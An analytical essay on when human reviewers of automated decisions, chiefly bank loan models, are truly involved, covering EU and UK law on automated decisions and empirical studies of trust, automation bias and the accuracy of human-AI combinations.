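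A reviewer who reads the applicant's bank statements, makes up her own mind and agrees with the model is really involved in the decision, even though the bank would have refused the applicant without her. If she had found that the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name, she would have disagreed with the model, and the applicant would have got the loan.

A bank therefore can't tell from a high rate of agreement whether an officer is more like the clerk or the careful reviewer. It could find out by giving her some practice files with a false score, and others with the right score but an important fact changed, such as whether the applicant has a job. If her decisions follow the score every time, she isn't reviewing the files.

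A harder case is an official who relies on a score made elsewhere. Suppose a housing department rejects every applicant whom a private credit agency scores below 300, and an official signs the letters. If his manager would reverse any exception he made, his judgement could not change the outcome. If the manager would accept exceptions, the official can make them, but he sees only the score and cannot tell which applicants deserve one. Either way, the agency's analysts and whoever chose the cutoff of 300 made the judgements that shaped the refusal.

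The test also has the problem it had with the applicant who had two sufficient grounds for refusal. If three officers vote and all refuse, no single officer could have changed the result, but it would be absurd to say that none was involved. The solution is again to consider the votes together.

Designers pass the first part of the test, since the applicant would have got her loan if they had set the cut-off at 15%. They can reasonably be asked to defend the cut-off they chose. But they have never heard of her, so nothing particular to her could have affected their judgement. When she asked to speak to a person, she meant someone who would consider her case, and the designers were involved only in the policy.

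### Facts that the model doesn't have

A person may have information that the model lacks, which is one reason to involve people in automated decisions. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would ignore the formula, even though it may have been accurate for uninjured professors for years.

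To get from this example to a case for human reviewers, we need four premises:

1. Some facts that affect the outcome are not among the model's inputs.
2. The reviewer can find out about them.
3. She can tell how they change the outcome.
4. She leaves the prediction alone when there are no such facts.

Some facts are almost certainly missing from the form that the model used. Whether the reviewer can find them depends on how the organisation sets up her job. An officer who sees only the form can't discover them, but one who phones the applicant and asks for a payslip could learn that the applicant moved house to be near her mother and still has her job.

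In Meehl's example, we can judge what the new fact means without records of other professors with broken legs, because we understand why a man with a broken leg stays at home. The doctors who knew why asthmatic patients with pneumonia had done so well also had this kind of causal knowledge. But most of what an officer learns is less decisive. She may notice that an applicant sounded nervous, or that his business plan seems optimistic, and have little idea how much either should change a risk of 14%.

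Meehl thought that people should overrule a formula when the reason is as clear as the broken leg in his example, and otherwise very rarely, because experts tend to see too many exceptions. An officer who overrules the model for weak reasons could easily do more harm than good.

A critic could also reply that the person only needs to supply the missing fact, not make the decision. That wouldn't work with Meehl's formula, which had no variable for a broken leg, but it might work with a language model, which can read a letter about an injury or a new job. Someone still has to discover the fact and realise that it matters, and applicants often don't know what would help them. The broken-leg case therefore supports giving somebody the time and access to investigate, but not requiring an officer to approve each decision after reviewing the same data the model used.

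### Someone to answer for the decision

People may also want a human to make a decision so that somebody is responsible for it. On this argument, a person must control each decision because someone should answer for a harmful one, a computer model can't, and people can fairly answer only for what they control.

Even if someone must answer for automated decisions, it does not follow that someone must control each one. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer is answerable even though no engineer inspected that particular car. A bank can likewise correct an applicant's file, compensate her and change its model, whether or not an officer looked at her application. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can no longer predict how the machines will behave. This gap seems small for a loan model, because the bank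 chose to refuse people on the basis of the score, even though it may not have foreseen this particular refusal.

Adding a reviewer can make responsibility harder to place. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who work with automated systems as a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for failures over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. If the clerk who approves everything signs a wrongful refusal, the bank can blame her instead of its model or its managers. A reviewer can fairly share responsibility only if she had the power, time and information to decide otherwise.

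### Discretion and mercy

A benefit office's software stops a woman's payments because she missed a deadline. She missed it because her child was in hospital. All the software's facts are right, and it applied the rule correctly, but many people would want an official to make an exception.

Here the official departs from the rule because it gives a bad result, though nobody disputes the facts or the prediction. In the broken-leg case, by contrast, new information shows that the prediction is wrong. Aristotle thought that justice sometimes requires departing from a rule. Laws are general, so they will fit some cases badly, and a good judge decides those cases as the lawmaker would have if he had known about them. Mercy goes further, because the official may let someone off even though the rule fits her case well.

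An office could write exceptions into its software for hospital stays, bereavements and floods. This would help many people, but it can't cover a situation that nobody thought of. Making the rule more lenient for everyone doesn't solve this either, because someone can still narrowly miss the new limit for an unusual reason.

Discretion also allows favouritism. An official who can make exceptions for sympathetic people can also make them for people who resemble him, and those who are shy or don't speak the language well may never get one. An office can reduce this problem by recording each exception and the reason for it, and by adding common exceptions to the rule. The argument for discretion is stronger for benefits than for loans. A benefit office exists to help people in need, while a bank that lends out of mercy to someone who can't repay may leave her worse off.

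### Respect for the person judged

The last argument is that a decision that seriously affects someone's life should come from another person, who can understand what it means to them. On this view, a model can't understand this, so leaving the decision to a model treats them as a thing to be sorted, however accurate the model is.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on the need for the state to treat people as individuals, or on the wider effects of machine decisions on society. He concluded that none of these justifies a general right. To deal with problems such as discrimination, he would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

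Huq's doubts are strongest when we compare machine decisions with the human decisions people actually get. Juries usually give no reasons. An official with a hundred files to clear by the evening may have no more information about an applicant than the model has, and may not care about the applicant. An organisation can also let people submit evidence and receive reasons when a machine decides.

But a right to a good machine decision doesn't fully satisfy someone who wants another person to hear her out. She may accept that the model is well calibrated and still want to explain herself to somebody who could change the result. A reviewer who silently approves her file doesn't help with this, because she never learns that he exists. An appeal would help much more. Respect is therefore a reason to offer people a hearing, but not to require human approval of every decision.

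### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. By default, therefore, a human must be involved before the decision is made, but an organisation that relies on either of these two exceptions can provide human involvement afterwards instead.

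The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. The EU's data protection authorities warned against this in their 2018 guidelines. Under these, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies a system's output without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This standard is close to the causal test, and the clerk who approves everything would fail it.

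In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. The closures therefore counted as automated decisions, and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them. On the same day, the court found that the same rules applied to Ola, a rival company whose software calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

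Uber's difficulty was partly in proving human involvement. From the outside, a careful reviewer who agrees with the software looks like one who never opens the file, so a company needs records of what its reviewers examined and when they disagreed. The EU's Platform Work Directive will soon give drivers more specific protection. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the directive has its own rules on human oversight and on human review of automated decisions. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

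### A score made elsewhere

The official who relies on an outside score resembles the bank in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. The bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to delete entries that she said were wrong. It sent her the score and a broad description of its method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

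This would have left her with nobody to ask, because the agency could refuse on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The court thought organisations could get around Article 22 in this way, and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if it plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that had referred the case said a low score led banks to refuse credit "in almost all cases".

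Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes the judgment to mean that Article 22 can apply even if humans at the bank were involved, as long as they almost always followed the score. This correctly describes the result, but the court did not rule on how much a loan officer must do before her own decision stops being automated. It didn't have to, because it treated the agency's calculation of the score as the decision, and everyone in the case accepted that this step was automated.

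The court's reasoning also relies heavily on the phrase "in almost all cases", which Verfassungsblog (2023) notes came from the referring court's description. Like any rate of agreement, it does not by itself show that officers were deferring to the score, because careful officers might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score if the score were very good. Applying the causal test would also require knowing what the officers would have done if the applicant's file had been different and her score the same. A court may find that hard to establish, but it can at least count how often a low score led to a refusal.

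The judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects an applicant even if she doesn't object. This could change, because the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in another part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the new version as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member state governments in the Council appeared to have dropped this change.

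A later draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would make the contract exception easier to use by explaining that an organisation can rely on it even if a human could also have taken the decision. This matters for loans because a bank that employs loan officers would struggle to argue that no human could have taken the decision.

Article 22 has not changed yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. A draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act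 expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### The British standard

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics. The government can also make regulations about what does and doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

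This definition should exclude the clerk, and the point about profiling should make it harder for a lender to claim human involvement when an officer merely follows a score. But whether a human was involved matters less than it used to, because the Act lets organisations take most significant decisions by computer alone. It keeps tight restrictions only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As a result, a person will usually look at a British applicant's case only if she asks.

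### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another article requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

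The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, so they won't cover credit models until 2 December 2027. For systems used as safety components in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026), a Greek news report.

Article 14 describes more fully than Article 22 what a person needs to affect a decision. Someone who can't interpret a score, or has no authority to reverse it, can't change the outcome by judging differently. But the article mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, and it generally doesn't require anyone to examine each case before a decision takes effect. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A bank might comply by having one trained officer monitor thousands of loan decisions. A refused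 applicant would then have to rely on Article 22 to get a person to look at her case.

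## Whether a human in the loop raises trust and corrects errors

A bank that has a loan officer review its model's decisions may hope that applicants will trust those decisions more and that the officer will catch the model's mistakes. Either could happen without the other. An applicant who reads that an officer reviews every application may feel reassured even if the officer never opens her file, and an officer could correct hundreds of errors without any applicant knowing.

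### Telling people that a human is involved

In 2020, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo published an online experiment testing whether people trust AI in public services more when they are told that humans are still involved in the decisions. As the title of her paper suggests, she found this assurance important for public trust. But any trust people gain from this assurance alone depends on what they imagine the human does.

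Whether human involvement raises trust also depends on the kind of decision. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 people in Hungary about imaginary decisions on medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. Some participants read about decisions with human involvement, and others read about decisions supported by an automated AI system. Participants trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except for investments. AI support reduced trust less among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

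Loan decisions could follow either the exception or the general pattern. Lending resembles investing because both involve predicting whether money will come back, but it also resembles hiring because the system judges the applicant. The experiment also compared human involvement with AI support, so a general preference for people over machines could explain the result. It doesn't show how much adding a human reviewer to a model increases trust in it.

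People may value human involvement because of what they expect it to bring. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, lists several such expectations. Patients may assume that a doctor who works with an AI system can explain its diagnosis, take their circumstances into account, change her mind if they persuade her, and answer for mistakes. If so, when an experiment mentions a human but not explanations or appeals, the measured effect of human involvement will include the effects of all these expectations.

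In a 2023 experiment with a loan scenario, Yurrita and colleagues separately varied whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. According to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the experiment found no evidence that human oversight did. Perceived fairness isn't the same as trust, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, this is what we would expect if people want a human involved mainly because a human might change the result.

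Rejected borrowers in a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out, according to *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). But a 2025 study by Yurrita and colleagues found that it does matter who the human decision-makers are. Being told that a human reviewed her file may therefore mean little to an applicant until she knows whether that person was a trained officer or a temporary worker with a quota.

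Trust can also rise while people feel less in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had people in the United Kingdom read about tax, welfare and bail decisions that officials made with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed the AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions instead stressed that people couldn't understand the AI's decisions, that the government couldn't easily stop using it, or that nobody could challenge the results. Efficiency can apparently raise trust without a human in charge, at least until people learn that they can't object.

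### The same explanation from a person and a program

If people trust human decision-makers partly because they expect them to explain their decisions, then the human's advantage should shrink when human and automated decisions come with the same explanation. Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl tested this in *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations* (2021), analysing responses from 196 of 200 participants. Participants read about a person who had been refused a home loan. They saw the applicant's details, a ranking of the 11 factors by importance, and three counterfactuals, such as that the lender would have approved the loan if the co-applicant had earned at least $800 a month. Half read that an automated system had made the decision and supplied this information, and half read that an employee had.

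On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the automated decision 3.68 for informational fairness and the human one 3.47, a statistically significant difference, but their ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. The preference for the automated decision was stronger among people who knew more about AI, while those who knew little showed no significant preference.

Informational fairness is about whether people get adequate information and explanations, so participants didn't necessarily think the automated decision was fairer overall. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest, based on participants' comments, that the program seemed free of emotion and subjectivity. The format of the explanations may also have favored the program. We expect a program to rank 11 factors and give exact thresholds, but it would be odd for an employee to know that $800 a month would have changed her mind. The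 participants were young (26 on average) and were judging someone else's refusal. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people won't trust a decision without human involvement.

### Letting people adjust the output

A user can also be the human in the loop by adjusting a model's output before acting on it. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. Wang and colleagues, whose experiment measures how job seekers weigh human involvement against accuracy, note that this held even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecast much. This suggests that people wanted some control, but not necessarily a lot.

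*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, and could earn more for accurate predictions. For each batch of predictions they chose between the estimates of a statistical model and those of another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the estimates they received, while the other could change them first.

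Participants who couldn't change anything still chose the model 66% of the time. The option to make changes raised this by 7 percentage points. People with that option also rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those without it. These results measure reliance among people who used the model to predict students' scores, and the students themselves might have felt differently.

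Correcting a system can also remind people of its faults. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had 107 people check a program that found faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed, although its accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

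The paper's abstract also reports that giving feedback lowered trust, but that result comes from the team's earlier, smaller study. In the expanded experiment, trust did not differ significantly between the groups, and it made no significant difference whether people believed the program was learning from their corrections. In two other experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants changed the list of words that a program used to tell history textbooks from computer science textbooks, and this didn't affect their trust either. Everyone in those two experiments, including people who gave no feedback, thought the program was becoming more accurate, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

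Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember a program's plain mistakes better when they correct them, while adjusting its answers on matters of opinion brings the program closer to their own way of thinking. A loan officer who spends her days fixing misread dates of birth may come to think the model is worse than it is. If she then trusts it less, her distrust would be a poor guide to the model's accuracy, though it might lead her to check more files.

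### How many errors a reviewer has to fix

A reviewer makes a model's decisions more accurate only if she fixes more errors than she adds. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. If a reviewer overturns 5% of those 900, she adds 45 errors. She then has to fix more than 45 of the model's 100 errors, or 45%, to improve accuracy overall.

In general, if the model is right with probability a and the reviewer overturns a share w of its correct outputs, the share c of its errors that she fixes must satisfy

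c > w × a / (1 − a)

Here is what this means for a reviewer who wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs.

| Model's accuracy | Errors she adds per 1,000 decisions | Model's errors per 1,000 decisions | Share of these she must fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 300 | over 12% |
| 80% | 40 | 200 | over 20% |
| 90% | 45 | 100 | over 45% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | over 95% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 10 | impossible |

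A human reviewer improves accuracy only if more than half of the decisions she overturns were wrong. A reviewer who greatly improves a mediocre model's results can therefore worsen those of a very good one.

A human reviewer who is quite accurate on her own may not improve on an automated system. In-Mind describes a hypothetical AI system that gets 90% of diagnoses right, working with doctors who get 80% right. If each diagnosis is yes or no and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the system's, the system and the doctor will disagree on 26 patients in 100. The system will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in 8. If the doctor always follows her own judgement, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. She can improve on the system only if she can usually tell which disagreements are the ones where she is right.

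The condition changes if some errors cost more than others. The bank in our example loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. An officer who refuses loans that the model approved will save the bank money if more than one in ten of those borrowers would have defaulted, even if most of them would have repaid. But if she approves loans that the model refused, more than nine in ten of those borrowers must repay for the bank to gain. Refused applicants who ask to speak to a person hope to have the decision reversed, but an officer who is judged by the bank's profits will have more room to overrule the model's approvals than its refusals.

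### Humans and AI compared with either alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse.

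Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI, which writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
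|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The figures are in standard deviations. Which row matters depends on what an organisation would do otherwise. If a bank's loan officers now decide alone, giving them a good model will probably help. If the bank is instead deciding whether to add a reviewer to a model that is better than the reviewer, the second row suggests that doing so may make decisions worse.

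The averages combine experiments with very different results, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis measured the AI's performance alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody caught. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also tends to overstate its performance slightly, since luck is part of why it came out ahead.

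People improved more when the AI explained its output. They also improved more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. But these findings come from comparing experiments that may also have differed in other ways. Haag compared people who got advice with and without explanations in the same experiment, and found that the benefit of explanations was very small.

In the experiment with the maths test, participants who could adjust the estimates made them less accurate. They were less likely to change an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did change a bad one, they tended to change it by less. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes the loss of accuracy to people's need to contribute, which leads them to interfere with a system despite good intentions.

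These participants had little chance of doing better. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model had used, so they couldn't spot a decisive fact missing from its data, like the professor's broken leg. They never learned how accurate their predictions had been, and because they were in Switzerland, they needed some of the facts explained. The results apply to reviewers who only re-examine the model's data, which may include many loan officers but not one who phones the applicant.

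### Automation bias

A reviewer can also fail by disagreeing too rarely. Automation bias can lead her either to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't warn her. The crew of the Royal Majesty made the second mistake when their navigation system malfunctioned.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments on the effect of wrong advice. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, supported by what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its output before making their own judgement and others afterwards. Wrong output made people's judgements worse, especially when they saw it first. People who start from the machine's answer have to find a reason to reject it, without an earlier judgement of their own that would make a disagreement immediately obvious.

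Many laws assume that reviewers will do better than this. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. They include the GDPR, Canadian rules for federal agencies and a Washington State law that allows some uses of face recognition subject to "meaningful human review". Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight they call for.

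Reviewers sometimes ignore good advice rather than defer to it, and someone who sees too many false alarms may stop paying attention to any of them. Telling officers to be more suspicious of the model would lead them to catch more of its errors but also to overturn more of its correct outputs. If the model is 90% accurate, an officer who overturns 5% of its correct outputs has to fix more than 45% of its errors to improve on its accuracy. An officer who overturns 10% has to fix more than 90%.

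### A judge and a hotline that did better

Field studies of professionals have more favourable results. Many courts in the United States give judges a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment for bail decisions. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw the scores for some defendants but not for others. *Can AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Imai, 2024) reports how often the judge's decisions matched the assessment's recommendations, including in cases where the judge didn't see them.

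| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and score both favoured release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and score both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge favoured release, score favoured bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge favoured bail, score favoured release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the scores raised the judge's agreement with them from 69.9% to 75.5%, but the judge still went against them in about a quarter of cases. The overall share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed. A decision counted as an error if the judge released someone who then committed a new crime or imposed cash bail unnecessarily. By this measure, the scores did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but the scores alone would have done worse than the judge.

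A court that replaced this judge with the scores would therefore have made more errors. This only partly fits the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, since the judge was better than the scores but did not improve by seeing them. The case still shows that a reviewer who often disagrees with a system can be right to do so.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the trial followed one judge. Another judge might have done worse. The same judge decided cases with and without the scores, so what the judge learned from the scores could also have affected the cases without them. Imai and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect it. The count of errors also depends partly on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed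 defendant would have done if released.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at a child welfare hotline who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For some calls, the system had displayed miscalculated scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

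The workers had no way of knowing that the calculation had gone wrong, but they knew about the call, which is probably why they succeeded where the Swiss students failed. A worker who has just dealt with an alarming report has a reason, independent of the score's inputs, to doubt a low score. The same may be true of a judge who hears from the lawyers. The study shows that people can protect against a malfunction, a benefit that an average over normal cases will mostly miss. It doesn't show that the workers fixed enough errors to outperform a correctly working model on ordinary calls.

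### Whether trust outruns quality

Critics of human oversight argue that a human's presence raises people's trust more than it improves decisions. In-Mind illustrates this with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatments. One follows the system's plans automatically, while doctors at the other review them. Many patients would prefer the second hospital. But if its doctors can't tell good plans from bad ones, can't explain them or have no authority to change them, its patients are no safer and their extra trust is unwarranted.

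Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust applies here too. If the second hospital's doctors became so busy that they approved every plan unread, patients would have no way of noticing, so their trust would stay the same. Similarly, a loan officer who approves 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, but the bank can describe her work in its letters to applicants the same way it would describe an hour's investigation.

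The evidence supports part of this charge. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, letting people adjust the model's estimates increased their use of the model but made the predictions less accurate. However, the experiment measured the trust of the people making the adjustments. Whether human involvement affects the trust of decision subjects is uncertain, since Yurrita and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues found no sign of an effect in loan scenarios. The missing experiment would tell applicants about a reviewer, vary how good the reviewer is, let applicants learn something about her record, and check whether their trust changes with that record.

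In Green's version of the charge, a government agency can make a faulty algorithm acceptable by adding a person, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He thinks agencies shouldn't use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates people's rights, even with a human in the loop.

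The usual reply is that bad oversight should be designed better. Sele and Chugunova themselves say that the balance between use and accuracy depends on context, including how reliable the system is, how much the reviewer knows and whether she can examine the system's inputs. In-Mind recommends that an organisation first decide what the human should do, such as catch errors or hear objections, and then provide the training and working conditions she needs to do it.

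Some of the studies above suggest what this could involve. An officer could record her own view of a file before she sees the score. This should reduce automation bias, but it takes more time, and she may then cling to her first view. She should have information that the model lacks. She could also review only the files where her review is likely to help.

Appeals are one way to select those files. People who know of a mistake are more likely to complain, so suppose the model was wrong about 40 of 100 contested refusals. An officer who wrongly overturns 5% of the correct refusals adds 3 errors. To reduce the total number of errors, she has to fix more than 3 of the 40, or 7.5%, instead of 45%. The appeal is also the feature that made the procedure seem fairer to people in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment. The bank would still need to check some files at random to find errors that nobody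 contests.

The reply is only convincing if organisations test their reviewers. A bank could mix test files into an officer's normal work, some with known errors and some that are sound but look unusual, and count how many of each she overturns. This takes a fair number of files. If she caught 55 of 100 known errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 65%, so even 100 would barely show that it was above 45%. The test files should also be rare enough that she doesn't start looking for them.

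A single test may not be enough, because reviewers change as they get used to a system. An officer might check every score carefully in her first week and hardly any in her sixth month, and a short trial would record only the first week. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this problem. They propose giving some decision-makers the system throughout, some not at all, and starting or stopping it for others at random times. Comparing long-term users with people who have just started shows whether habit makes decisions worse. Taking the system away from some users shows whether they can still decide without it, which they would need to do if it failed.

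## Whether accuracy alone can justify trust

Suppose a bank's model is right more often than any of its loan officers, and the bank has good tests to prove it. The bank refuses an applicant without an explanation, and nobody looks at her file. If she could still have good grounds to trust the decision, this one case would show that explanations and human involvement aren't necessary conditions for warranted trust, although they may help.

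### The argument from reliability

Several philosophers think that such cases exist. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Trust in a way of making decisions is warranted if it rests on good evidence that the decisions are reliable.
2. Tests can provide that evidence.
3. Researchers can run the tests without knowing how a model reaches its results, and without anyone checking each result.
4. So warranted trust requires neither a causal explanation nor a human in the loop.

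This fits Jacovi and Miller's account of warranted trust, because a sabotaged model would do worse in the next round of tests and people would trust it less.

*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses the medical examples that Alex John London uses to support the argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. London adds that theories about causes have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. In a well-known case, doctors used drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a randomised trial that began in the 1980s, more than twice as many patients died on two of these drugs as on a placebo.

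Buijsman objects that a drug is different from the decision to prescribe it. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she chose it, for example because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. A model that makes such decisions in her place should have to meet the standard we set for doctors, not the one we set for drugs.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't weaken London's argument much. A doctor who says "It has helped similar patients" is citing a track record, and a bank could likewise tell an applicant that its model has been right about most people like her. The doctor does offer more, since she can explain what she means by "similar" and a colleague can disagree with her.

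Scott Robbins accepts that we need explanations for decisions that can harm people, but not for harmless ones, such as the moves of a Go-playing program. But he argues that requiring a machine-learning model to explain its decisions defeats the purpose of using one. To use an explanation, he says, someone has to know which considerations are acceptable, and a person who knows that could write them into an ordinary program instead.

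Buijsman replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. We can tell whether someone drives well, but we can't fully describe how to drive. The reply is even stronger for loans, because a reviewer needs to know very little to see that an applicant's religion is a bad reason to refuse her. To write a lending program, the reviewer would also have to know how to weigh a missed payment against ten years in the same job.

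Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that explanation tools only shift the problem of trust from the model to the tool. If we can't trust a model without seeing how it works, we shouldn't trust a tool meant to show us unless another tool confirms that the first is right, and so on. But as Buijsman points out, some tools describe part of a model's behaviour correctly. Anyone with access to a loan model can check a counterfactual explanation by changing the applicant's file as the explanation describes and running the model again. Durán and Jongsma's worry is more serious when a language model explains its own decision, because the explanation may leave out the factors that most influenced the decision.

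Explanations can therefore be useful and checkable without being necessary, so the strength of the argument from reliability depends on what tests can show.

### What a good test record can miss

A bank can test its model only on people it lent money to, so the tests don't show how many refused applicants would have repaid. When a refused applicant questions the decision, she is asking about a kind of decision whose accuracy nobody has checked.

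The bank could fill this gap by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects. It gains 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, so if 15% of these borrowers default, it loses an average of 500 euros per loan. Making 400 such loans would then cost about 200,000 euros and would let the bank estimate the group's default rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Few banks would do this without pressure from a regulator.

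An average can also hide a group for whom the model works badly. Suppose the model is correct for 92% of 950 employees but only 52% of 50 self-employed applicants. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but for the self-employed it is barely better than a coin toss. Testing that group separately would reveal the problem, but somebody has to think of doing so. An explanation that showed how much the model relies on payslips might prompt them to run that test.

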